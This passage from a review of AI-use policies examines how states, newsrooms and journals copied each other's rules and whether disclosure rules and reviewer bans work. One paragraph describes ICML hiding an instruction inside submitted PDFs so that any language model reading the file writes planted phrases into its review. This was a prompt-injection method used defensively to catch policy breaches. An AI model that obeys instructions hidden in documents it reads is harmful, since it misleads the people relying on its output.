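States cited each other 61 times. One of the researchers read each citing passage and checked whether the citing state had taken anything specific from the other, such as text, a named model or a policy template, and had acknowledged it.

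| How one state used another's work | Citations |
|---|---|
| Entry in a reference list or footnote | 36 |
| Item in a list of resources | 17 |
| Explicit adoption | 8 |

The eight adoptions are the clearest evidence of one state influencing another. Wisconsin's guidance describes some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington. North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington's model for combining human and AI work, and North Dakota built on a roadmap from North Carolina. At least half of the eight took something from Washington. Memon discloses that he helped write Washington's guidance. Washington published early, so other states had longer to find its guidance, but only four states cite California, which published even earlier.

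The eight adoptions may undercount copying. The network of 61 citations covers only links between states, so it leaves out TeachAI, the source of the most obvious copying. Utah adapted TeachAI's template but cites no other state in the network. Memon and colleagues also used only the latest version of each document, so a state that copied a neighbour in 2023 and rewrote the passage in 2025 would look independent.

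They then tested whether the guidance reflects local conditions, for example whether states with more rural pupils mention rural schools more often. The states that mentioned rural schools had a smaller rural population, with a median of 16.6 per cent against 28.1 per cent, though the difference could easily be chance. Numbers of pupils learning English, spending per pupil, broadband access and the party in control of the legislature did not reliably predict what the guidance covered either. The one exception was that states which discussed tribal communities had a far larger share of Native American pupils, with a median of 10.3 per cent against 0.4 per cent.

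This lack of tailoring would be expected if departments had borrowed their priorities. However, 36 documents are too few to reveal modest differences, and the coding recorded only whether a document mentions a topic, not how well the document covers it. Shared laws can also produce agreement without borrowing. Data privacy appears in 97 per cent of the documents, probably because the same federal privacy laws apply to schools in every state.

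### State bills and university policies

State legislatures seem to have copied one another much less. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, analysed more than 600 AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Repetition within a state was common, but copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions.

The definitions are an exception because legislators who want to regulate AI have to define it, and a definition can move from one state's law to another's without much change. The rest of a bill has to fit the state's existing laws and agencies and win votes. A school guidance document has to do neither, so a department with few staff can reprint a template. The two studies may also have measured similarity differently, so we should not read much into the size of the gap between their results.

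An analyst has to separate policies by state before counting matches, because repetition within a state, like identical policies from one publisher, is not diffusion between institutions.

The results for universities are harder to interpret. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment*, collected the AI policies of 130 American research universities. They found only eight business schools with their own policy and used sentence embeddings to compare each school's policy with its university's. The scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.99, with an average of 0.77. They concluded that the schools' policies differed from their universities' everywhere except Berkeley and Northwestern.

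Manikonda and Outlaw did not report how similar two unrelated universities' policies are, so it is unclear what counts as a high score here. All of these documents discuss chatbots, students and data security, which raises the score even without copying. An average of 0.77 suggests that the schools wrote their own policies if unrelated universities typically score 0.75, but that most schools started from their university's text if unrelated universities score 0.4. Eight pairs are also too few to settle the question for the other 122 universities.

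Manikonda and Outlaw also found that 95 per cent of the university policies use weak words such as "may" and "can" more often than strong ones such as "must" and "prohibited". The universities could have learned this caution from one another, but the weak words are much more common in ordinary English, so most documents might show the same pattern.

*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) examined the AI guidelines of universities and news organisations and found striking variation, even within one sector. Researchers who studied only newsrooms concluded nearly the opposite.

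### Newsroom guidelines and the argument from similarity

Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel*, approached 207 news organisations and obtained 52 AI guidelines from 12 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. Two people coded each document for 35 features, and nearly two-thirds of the features were largely the same across the sample. For example, 90 per cent of the guidelines call for transparency about AI use and 85 per cent for human supervision. They explained their findings with DiMaggio and Powell's theory of isomorphism.

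They also compared the wording, using a method previously used on investment treaties. They removed common words such as "the" and "on", broke each guideline into five-word sequences, and calculated a distance between every pair of guidelines, from 0 for identical sets of sequences to 1 for no sequences in common. For comparison, they did the same with ten general editorial guidelines, the kind that newsrooms had before AI.

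The AI guidelines were less alike than the general ones. The most common distance between two AI guidelines was above 0.6, while for the general guidelines it was between 0.4 and 0.6. Becker and colleagues suggest that editorial guidelines have had longer to converge and that convergence on AI has only begun. That is possible, but a single comparison from 2023 cannot show whether the texts are slowly growing alike or will stay different.

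The distances are probably more useful for comparing the two groups than for estimating how much text anyone copied. For two documents of equal length that repeat few phrases, a distance of 0.5 means that they share about half of their five-word sequences. Separate newsrooms are unlikely to share that many. Even the Geological Society of America, which openly follows COPE, shares only four such sequences with COPE's statement.

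Copying is harder to detect across languages than within one. Of the 52 guidelines, 31 were not in English and were machine-translated before comparison. If a Dutch editor had translated a paragraph from the BBC's guidelines, the machine translation back into English would have used different words. The guidelines did cluster by language, perhaps because editors read their neighbours' rules, or only because the method works better within a language.

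Becker and colleagues consider whether news organisations started from similar concerns and reached similar rules separately. They call this explanation "considerably less elegant" and argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours the view that the organisations modelled their policies on each other, though they admit they cannot prove it. The journal version, *Policies in parallel* (2025), calls isomorphism the likely explanation.

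Copying is not clearly the simpler explanation. Editors already cared about accuracy and about not deceiving readers when a tool arrived that invents facts and can produce realistic fake pictures. That is enough to explain why they wanted human checks and labels. Copying requires the assumption that newsrooms in 12 countries read one another's guidelines, some of which were internal documents.

Becker and colleagues have a better argument, based on earlier research that found little similarity among newsrooms' social media guidelines. Social media work in much the same way everywhere, so if a shared technology were enough to produce similar rules, those guidelines should have been similar too. But social media spread over years and on several platforms, while ChatGPT reached every newsroom at once. The older studies also used small samples and different questions.

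Similar content alone is weak evidence of copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the information requested in governments' public lists of the AI systems they use. Every register has fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and nearly all have one for the type of technology. Governments could include these fields without copying each other, because a list of systems needs names and owners. Only two registers have a field for a system's legal basis, and only the American register has one for how people can appeal.

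Das and Guha tested whether registers adopted around the same time resemble each other more, as they might if governments copied recent ones. They scored each pair's overlap in fields the way Memon and colleagues had scored overlap in sources. Pairs adopted within two years of each other scored 0.540 on average, and pairs further apart scored 0.504. If adoption dates made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 18 per cent of the time, so the test gives no good evidence of convergence. It does not rule out copying either, since a government can copy a five-year-old register.

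They warn that similarity can come from borrowing, but also from governments facing the same administrative problems, hearing the same ideas about good governance, or having few words to describe an AI system. They conclude that similar fields alone "cannot establish borrowing". To show that one government influenced another, a researcher would need evidence of a link between them, such as a shared template, technical assistance or an official's account of how the register was created.

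By that standard, the newsroom study shows less than its title suggests. The most common features of the guidelines, transparency and human supervision, are ones almost any editor would include. The details that editors had to choose are more informative. Of the 47 guidelines that call for transparency, only eight specify how to tell readers about AI use. Three of these put the notice at the end of the article, two in the byline, two in a register and one in a text box. Copying would normally have produced more agreement.

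The study's best evidence for isomorphism comes from background conversations, in which some organisations said they had held back their guidelines because they feared looking amateurish beside their peers. Becker and colleagues also report that the guidelines of the BBC and Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, became well known through conferences and trade publications. Both were at the centre of the main cluster in the wording comparison. Guidelines that others had copied would appear there, but so would guidelines that cover all the usual topics. So newsrooms did pay attention to one another, and interviews with the people who drafted the guidelines could show which texts they consulted.

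## Outcome studies and experiments: whether the rules work

Whether editors copied their AI rules matters much less if those rules make authors open about using AI and keep reviewers from putting confidential manuscripts into chatbots. Researchers have looked for these effects in published papers, journals' submission records and a randomised trial at one large conference.

### How researchers estimate the share of AI text

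It is hard to tell from one abstract whether a chatbot helped to write it. Estimating the share of AI text in ten thousand abstracts is much easier, because chatbots overuse certain words. He and Bu compared how often each adjective appears in human text and in AI text, and treated newer abstracts as a mixture of the two. If a word's frequency is h in human text and g in AI text, and the share of AI text is α, its expected frequency in the mixture is

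(1 − α)h + αg

If an adjective appears once in every 1,000 sentences written by people, 21 times in every 1,000 written by a chatbot, and now 5 times in every 1,000, α is (5 − 1)/(21 − 1), or 20 per cent. Other adjectives give slightly different values, so the method uses the α that makes the observed frequencies of all the adjectives most likely.

He and Bu checked their estimates in three other ways. They counted uses of 110 words typical of chatbots, measured how far word frequencies had risen above their earlier trends, and ran a sample of abstracts through an online detector. The monthly results from the first two correlated closely with those from the main method (0.94 and 0.98), and the detector's correlated less closely (0.66).

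An α of 20 per cent could mean that a chatbot wrote one abstract in five, or that it touched up a fifth of the text in every abstract. The method therefore cannot distinguish polishing, which most policies allow, from ghostwriting, which many do not. Methods that rely on a fixed list of words also go out of date. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 such words in the abstracts of engineering journals. By 2025 they were about twice as common as expected from their earlier trend. But their frequency peaked that June and had fallen by 12 per cent by December, as "showcase" and "crucial" became rarer and "paradigm" became more common. Authors were probably still using AI, but the chatbots' vocabulary may have changed, or authors may have learned to avoid words associated with AI.

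### Journals with and without a rule

A study by He and Bu, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, covered 5.2 million papers. The share of AI text rose steeply from 2023, about as fast at journals with an AI policy as at journals without one. The same was true within broad fields, within groups of countries, and at both open-access and subscription journals.

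Few of the policies were meant to curb AI use, although the title of He and Bu's paper says that they "fail to curb the surge". Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8 per cent let authors use AI for writing and editing, so an author can obey the rule and use as much AI as before. He and Bu accept this and suggest that the policies may be intended to regulate AI use, not prevent it.

Without adoption dates, the comparison would also have trouble detecting a real effect. A journal that wrote its rule in December 2024 counts as having had one throughout 2023. Papers take months to appear, so many of those published just after a rule took effect had been submitted before it. Both problems make the two groups look more alike than they were. He and Bu therefore say that their results do not necessarily mean the policies are ineffective.

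Disclosure is a fairer test, because nearly all the policies ask for it. He and Bu searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1 per cent) disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in early 2025, when the estimated share of AI text was roughly 17 per cent, about 40 times the disclosure rate. He and Bu describe this as 40 papers with signs of AI for every one that disclosed it, but that conversion is rough because the 17 per cent is a share of text, not of papers. If many papers contain a little AI text, the number that used AI without disclosing it is higher.

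Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70 per cent of the journals had one, so this is roughly what we would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure. The inference is loose because 76 papers is a small sample and journals with policies may publish more or fewer papers than those without. Still, this result counts more against the disclosure rule than the parallel growth in AI text does.

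### Replies and a second measurement

The October 2026 paper *When disclosure rules are not enough* makes the opposite point about the rise in disclosure, noting that He and Bu suggest policies may be moving some researchers towards openness but that their analysis does not establish this. Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist whom Bradford interviewed, thought undisclosed use was probably even more common than estimated. Glynn also objected to He and Bu's description of silent authors as cautious, saying, "I would describe it as a lie."

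Cokyasar's new count suggests that the 0.1 per cent figure is too low, at least in engineering. Cokyasar drew a random sample of 12,866 articles, including many behind subscriptions, and read every stored document that his search flagged as containing a disclosure. One article from 2023 disclosed AI help with its text, as did 1.1 per cent of articles from 2024 and 3.7 per cent from 2025. The study by He and Bu relied mostly on open-access copies, which include few Elsevier papers, and Elsevier published 79 of Cokyasar's 98 disclosing articles. Without Elsevier, his 2025 figure is 1.3 per cent. That is still three times He and Bu's rate for early 2025, so differences in field, timing and the definition of a disclosure probably matter too.

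In 2025, 7.0 per cent of the Elsevier articles disclosed AI use, compared with 2.2 per cent at the open-access publisher MDPI, 1.4 per cent at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration in the manuscript. Wiley exempts basic help with grammar, so its authors have somewhat less to declare, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Cokyasar concludes that the figures largely reflect where publishers ask authors to declare AI use.

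Even 3.7 per cent is far below actual use. Before ChatGPT, 33 per cent of engineering abstracts contained at least one of Cokyasar's 31 words, and since March 2023 about 54 per cent have. The wording of at least a fifth of abstracts has therefore probably changed, though some authors may have picked up the words from reading AI-assisted papers. Over the same period, only 1.7 per cent of articles disclosed AI help.

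### What authors and reviewers declare

Journals that ask every author about AI use at submission have better records of it than anyone who searches published papers. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024, after the group had made disclosure compulsory. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7 per cent of them. In surveys, 50 to 76 per cent of researchers said they used AI in their research, but they may not have used it on every manuscript, so the gap overstates how many authors concealed their use.

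*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that authors declared AI use in 2.7 per cent of 82,829 manuscripts at 13 JAMA Network journals. The monthly rate rose from 1.6 per cent in September 2023 to 4.2 per cent in May 2025. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on one of these journals, *JAMA Network Open*. It ran 7,251 published articles through a commercial detector, which flagged 11.3 per cent of those from March 2025. Of the 195 articles flagged over the whole period, six disclosed AI help with the writing. The detector flagged only six of the 15 articles that disclosed such help, so it probably missed a lot of light editing.

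Authors at AI conferences disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64 per cent of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and 40 per cent of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology.

| Where | How authors disclose | Share disclosing AI use |
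|---|---|---|
| He and Bu's full papers, early 2025 | Varies by journal | 0.4% |
| Engineering articles outside Elsevier, 2025 | Varies by journal | 1.3% |
| JAMA Network submissions, May 2025 | Question at submission | 4.2% |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | Compulsory question at submission | 5.7% |
| Elsevier engineering articles, 2025 | Separate declaration in the paper | 7.0% |
| EMNLP 2025 accepted papers | Checklist or main text | 40% |
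| ICLR 2026 submissions | Separate section in the paper | 64% |

Machine learning researchers probably use AI more than doctors do and are less embarrassed to admit it, so the form alone cannot explain the difference. ICLR also rejects, without review, papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists simply won't disclose AI use.

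The many ICLR statements are less useful than one might expect. Nearly all of them (96.5 per cent) mention editing the text, but only 2.1 per cent mention synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure mattered most for uses such as generating synthetic data and proposing hypotheses, and hardly mattered for editing. One three-paragraph statement denying that AI had contributed to the ideas or the data appeared word for word in 95 unrelated submissions, and Pangram flagged it as AI-written. Mohapatra and Pruthi call such statements "performative" because they are meant to comply with the rule, not to inform anyone.

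ICLR has since made the section compulsory and listed the tasks authors should cover. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) covers the statements in 160 submissions to the 2027 conference. In 98, authors reported using AI for more than help with the text or the literature, and in 24 they reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. Authors had more to report because AI agents improved a great deal over that year, but naming specific tasks probably also makes vague answers harder to give.

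Reviewers declare AI use less often than authors do. The JAMA Network asks reviewers about AI when they submit a review, and Science Editor (2025) reports that 0.7 per cent declared any use between July 2023 and March 2025. JAMA forbids reviewers to enter any part of a manuscript or review into a chatbot. For many who had used one, declaring it would have meant admitting that they broke this rule.

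### Whether honesty costs authors

Authors may not disclose AI use because they expect disclosure to count against them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran the largest set of experiments on this, 13 in all, with more than 3,000 participants. Participants trusted people less if those people disclosed AI use, even when the participants had already suspected it, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). The loss of trust was smaller among participants with favourable views of AI.

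Most of those experiments did not concern scientific papers, and the results for science are more mixed. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) compared research abstracts written by people, written by a language model, and edited by a model. According to Leysen and colleagues, machine learning experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and most often preferred the edited version. Readers who expect AI everywhere may find a label reassuring, which would fit the high disclosure rates at AI conferences. However, Leysen and colleagues also cite an analysis of real peer review in which reviewers gave weak papers, but not strong ones, lower scores when a detector found AI text in them. Those reviewers were reacting to the text, and possibly to its quality, rather than to a disclosure of AI use.

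Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. To test this on AI reviewers, they took 150 real ICLR submissions, replaced only the body of the AI-use section, and had six AI models fill in the conference's review form for up to nine versions of each paper. This produced 23,652 reviews.

Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research feedback did not significantly change any model's ratings. All six models gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer accepts the top 27.4 per cent of papers. Switching one accepted paper to the agent statement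 made these models reject it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than when they reviewed it again unchanged.

If human reviewers behave in the same way, authors who disclose light editing face no penalty, and the penalty falls on those whose disclosures editors most need. That could explain why the 2026 ICLR statements contain thousands of admissions about polishing and few about hypotheses or data, but the same pattern would appear if most authors simply used AI for polishing. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that journals' guidance for reviewers covers reviewers' own use of AI but does not appear to address how they should weigh an author's disclosure, and it treats this gap as a problem of fair procedure.

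Authors may leave AI use undisclosed because they think disclosure is unnecessary, as well as out of fear. In a reply to a reader's letter, *Author AI Disclosure*, JAMA researchers suggested that authors disagree about which uses need disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which non-disclosers gave a similar reason, saying they had judged their own use appropriate. Hiding AI statements from reviewers until after the decision would help authors who are afraid to disclose, and a checklist of tasks would help those unsure what to disclose.

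### A reviewer ban before and after

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals, checked whether its ban on AI in peer review had worked. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024 through a detector. The detector found AI text in 46 comments in the quarter before the ban and in 34 in the last quarter of 2023, when the ban was in force. The number then began rising again and reached 348 in 2024, about 87 a quarter.

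Evanko and Di Natale describe the initial drop as more than 50 per cent, but a fall from 46 to 34 is 26 per cent. Even that fall may be due to chance, since a gap this large would appear about one time in five if the two quarters had the same underlying rate and a similar number of reviews. The ban may have kept the later numbers lower than they would otherwise have been, but the AACR has no comparison group to test this.

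Authors submitting to the AACR were also reluctant to disclose their use of AI. Fewer than a quarter disclosed it, although the AACR required them to, while the detector found AI text in 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024. infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025) takes the disclosure figure from a *Nature* news report.

### Trials at AI conferences

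Conferences can run experiments that journals rarely attempt, because they handle thousands of papers on one timetable. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, the organisers randomly chose which reviews a language model would comment on. According to the summary in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which reviews had received feedback found the revised ones more informative. The study tested an AI tool rather than a rule about AI use. At AAAI-26, a general AI conference, the organisers added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers, including every paper that was fully reviewed, so there was no comparison group without AI reviews.

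The best evidence on a rule comes from ICML, which banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. For 2026 it wrote two rules. The conservative one prohibited AI altogether. Under the permissive one, reviewers could use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative rule, and reviewers stated which they preferred. ICML announced in the policy that it would assign some reviewers to a rule at random, partly to inform later policies.

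Kim and colleagues, who included some of the organisers, randomised twice. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive rule, they first moved a random tenth to reviewers who all had to follow the conservative rule.

| Outcome | Moved to the conservative rule (1,686 papers) | Left under the permissive rule (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
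| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Second, they randomly assigned one of the two rules to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either, and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores under the two rules differed by 0.002 points, so the choice of rule made almost no difference to which papers were accepted. Reviews under the permissive rule were slightly longer.

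The rule changed how reviewers behaved. Pangram judged 48 per cent of reviews to be human-written among reviewers assigned the ban, against 35 per cent among those assigned the permissive rule. This 13-point difference is a randomised estimate of how much an AI rule changes behaviour, which none of the journal studies can provide. But fewer than half of the reviews under a total ban looked human, which suggests that many reviewers ignored it.

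The small difference also limits what we can learn from the trial about AI use itself. If the permissive rule moved only 13 reviewers in 100 to AI text, any effect of AI on their scores shows up in the group average at about an eighth of its real size. The confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by 0.128, the exact difference in detected AI text, gives a range of about half a point either way on a six-point scale. An effect of half a point could easily change a decision on a borderline paper. This calculation assumes that the rule affects scores only through AI text that Pangram can detect. The near-zero result therefore does not contradict the finding, cited by Leysen and colleagues, that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores.

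In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive rule admitted using it in ways the rule prohibited. Some blamed their workload, and others were unsure what was allowed. Only about 7 per cent of those eligible replied, and the organisers left out reviewers they had already caught breaking the rules, so the true rates could be quite different.

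ICML hid an instruction in the PDF of each submitted paper to detect AI-written reviews. A language model that read the file would work two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, into its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to work without AI. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught. The chance of wrongly accusing even one reviewer was about 1 in 10,000. But the method was public for most of the review period and easy to evade, so it mainly caught people who pasted in a chatbot's output unread.

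### Whether the reasons for the rules still hold

Some rules rest on claims about what AI does badly, and those claims go out of date. In January 2023, WAME pointed to false references produced by a version of ChatGPT that could not search the web, which current models can do. Invented references have not disappeared. ICLR still lists them among the results of careless AI use, and according to RheumNow, JAMA's latest guidance bars AI from reference lists altogether. But Wiki Education's check of AI-flagged articles found far more false citations to real sources than invented sources. A journal that checks only whether each reference exists will miss the false citations to real sources.

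Funders and journals that keep AI out of reviewing often say it judges poorly. Fichtl and colleagues tested this on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, using the versions the human reviewers had seen. They generated reviews with OpenAI's GPT-5 and two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 and Qwen3. Human reviewers gave the ICLR papers an average of 4.3 out of 10, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the other two gave 7.9. GPT-5 ranked the papers somewhat as people did (a correlation of 0.62), but the other two models' scores were almost unrelated to the human ones.

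GPT-5 was better at finding faults than at scoring. Its reviews covered 46 per cent of the human reviewers' concerns that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential. It wrote about 3,400 words for each ICLR paper, against 450 for a person, and listed a median of 36 concerns, against 11. After adjusting for length, Fichtl and colleagues found that it matched the human reviewers about as well as the humans matched one another. But human reviewers are not a very high standard. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that the organisers had planted in a paper.

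These models were already old when Fichtl and colleagues published, and newer ones are not all lenient. In October and November 2026, Leysen and colleagues had recent models rate 150 ICLR submissions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average of 8.1, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 4.3 and rated only 17 per cent of the papers a weak acceptance or better. The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. Banning AI reviews because AI overrates papers is therefore out of date for some models, but an editor who allows them would still get quite different verdicts depending on which model a reviewer used.

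The reviewer rules also assume that somebody can detect a breach. Detectors now rarely flag text written before ChatGPT. The AACR's detector flagged 4 of 12,908 reviewer comments from that period, and the same error rate would produce about 28 false accusations among ICML's 90,822 main-track reviews. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector, which read whole articles, flagged up to 2.2 per cent in some months before chatbots were popular, a rate that would produce about 2,000 false accusations at ICML.

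Detectors do much worse at separating permitted from forbidden use. Kim and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often labelled a review as AI-written when a person had written it and used AI only to polish it. Many rules, including ICML's permissive one, allow such polishing. A detector can help enforce a total ban, but under a partial ban it will flag reviewers who followed the rule as well as those who broke it.

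### Is the disclosure rule decoupled?

Most journals' disclosure rules seem to have little connection to practice. Few editors check what authors declare, and the rate of declared AI use remains far below any estimate of actual use. Roy Perlis, who edits JAMA's AI channel, told a reporter, "We simply have to trust authors to be honest", according to a blog that reposted the interview (Awesome Capital, 2026).

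The journals' motives fit Meyer and Rowan's theory less well. Editors at JAMA, the BMJ Group and the AACR counted how few of their authors complied and published the results, which an organisation that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to do. The rate of declared AI use at JAMA also more than doubled in under two years. Journals seem to mean the rule sincerely but have not found a way to enforce it. The clearest contrast is ICML's ban on AI use by reviewers. The organisers looked for breaches and punished them, but many reviewers still carried on as before.

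A better study of disclosure rules would use the dates on which journals adopted them. If disclosure rises from 1 to 4 per cent at journals that adopt a rule in March, and from 1 to 2 per cent over the same months at journals that adopt one a year later, the rule's effect is the three-point rise minus the one point that would have happened anyway, or two points. Because journals adopt rules at different times, a researcher can repeat the comparison many times and check that disclosure was changing at the same rate in both groups beforehand. A good starting point would be the nearly 800 journals that, by He and Bu's count, added a disclosure rule between January and October 2025. The researcher would need to date papers by submission rather than publication, and count all the journals that one publisher switched on the same day as a single case.

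A journal could learn more by randomly showing half its authors an open question about AI on the submission form and the other half a list of tasks to tick. The two groups would use AI equally often on average, so the journal could attribute any difference in what they declared to the form, without using an AI detector. It would need about 1,900 manuscripts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in declared use from 4 to 6 per cent. The JAMA Network received nearly 4,000 manuscripts a month during Perlis and colleagues' study, so it could collect enough in about a month.

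## Revisions: whether rules change when evidence arrives

By early 2026, JAMA and the BMJ Group had found that few of their authors disclosed AI use, and the largest search of published papers had found a disclosure in about one paper in a thousand. Editors who adopted a disclosure rule because they expected it to work should react to figures like these, while editors who copied the rule have no reason to change it until the policy they copied changes. The reasons editors give for a revision are therefore useful evidence of why they adopted the rule, although a short announcement may leave out what prompted the change.

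### *Science* drops its ban

*Science* banned AI-written text in January 2023 and allowed it ten months later. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), authors could use AI in their writing from 16 November if they disclosed it in the cover letter and acknowledgements and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt. Holden Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had begun with a very restrictive rule "while monitoring thoughts and responses across the broad scientific community", and that the new rule reflected changes at ICMJE, WAME and CSE.

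Both reasons concern what other people find acceptable. In January Thorp had called AI text plagiarism and worried that shortcuts made authors careless, but the reasons he gave in November included no evidence that AI-assisted papers in other journals had turned out better than he feared. Purdy found that every other policy in his sample already allowed AI-generated content, so the change brought *Science* into line with the rest. Opinion is still a kind of evidence here, because what colleagues regard as normal partly determines whether a paper counts as its authors' own work, though not whether its references are correct.

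The editors kept most of the ban on images. Vinson and Kmec's *AI in Publishing* quotes the original rule, which barred AI text and images "without explicit permission from the editors". The November rule kept that condition for images. The editors said their position might change with copyright law and industry standards.

### COPE and ICMJE

COPE revised its 2019 retraction guidelines in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now recommends retracting papers for misrepresentation, including fraud, identity theft and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence". COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the main reason for the update was systematic problems with peer review such as paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. She also cited a rise in retractions and complaints about how long they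 took, but did not mention low rates of AI disclosure.

The new ground for retraction makes sense for paper mills, where hidden AI use often means that nobody did the research. It makes less sense for an honest author who forgot to mention that a chatbot had improved the English. So few authors disclose AI use that if editors applied the rule literally, they would have to retract the large majority of AI-assisted papers. Authors who realise the omission after publication also have a reason to keep quiet about it.

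To write the guidelines, COPE consulted editors and publishers, searched the literature and read publishers' integrity pages. A publisher that now follows COPE may therefore be following a version of its own rule. COPE did not involve the independent investigators who find many faulty papers, although Chescheir expected their feedback to shape later revisions.

ICMJE revises its recommendations on a schedule. It added AI in May 2023, and in January 2024 it published further changes on how authors should acknowledge AI and how reviewers may use it. None of the changes it listed for January 2025 were on AI, though one concerned authors' responsibility for the accuracy of their references. In January 2026, it gave AI its own section. ICMJE publishes an annotated copy with each update, so outsiders can see what changed, but it does not give reasons in its lists of changes.

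The new section opens by calling AI use "ubiquitous", and it cites no figures on whether authors obey the existing rules. But ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors "may not disclose AI use when queried", which seems to come from experience. JAMA, an ICMJE member, already had two years of data showing this, so the members may well have had its results in mind. If so, they learned that authors hide AI use but added no method for detecting it. For retractions, ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* refers editors to COPE's 2025 guidelines.

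### The revisions of 2026

Many journals and publishers rewrote their AI policies between June and December 2026. In June the American Physical Society, which had allowed authors and reviewers to use AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing, widened the permitted uses. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, attributes this to the society's recognition of how quickly AI was developing. Elsevier revised its policy on 18 August. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) describes the clearer rules on images as one of the most important changes. Authors may now use AI to help make a flow chart or a timeline, but not to create or alter a microscope image that serves as evidence.

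Springer Nature and Oxford University Press (OUP) both announced new rules on 10 September. Springer Nature's editors now consider how an author used AI and how risky that use was, according to its press release *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance to support responsible AI*. Improving language and cleaning data count as fairly low-risk. Interpreting results needs more human oversight, and authors may not use AI to generate their conclusions. Putting data cleaning in the low-risk group is questionable, because discarding the wrong measurements can change a result. The company's evidence was that more than 70 per cent of researchers see publisher guidance as increasingly important, which shows demand for rules but not how well the old ones worked.

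OUP had better evidence. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of the more than 2,600 researchers OUP surveyed were unclear about what AI use they should disclose. One respondent wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", because the rules were unclear. OUP reasonably responded with guidelines on what to disclose. But 44 per cent also feared that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and clearer instructions won't remove that fear. Only 36 per cent kept records of their AI use, so most authors would struggle to meet a detailed disclosure rule even if they understood it. The survey did not measure what researchers declared in their papers. OUP also surveyed researchers in 2024, so it could ask the same question again in two years and see whether the 74 per cent has fallen.

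The two companies made their announcements on the same day, so neither can have been reacting to the other's, though publishing staff may have known of each other's plans. OUP's survey gave it a separate reason, and the spread of AI through ordinary research was a cause of both announcements.

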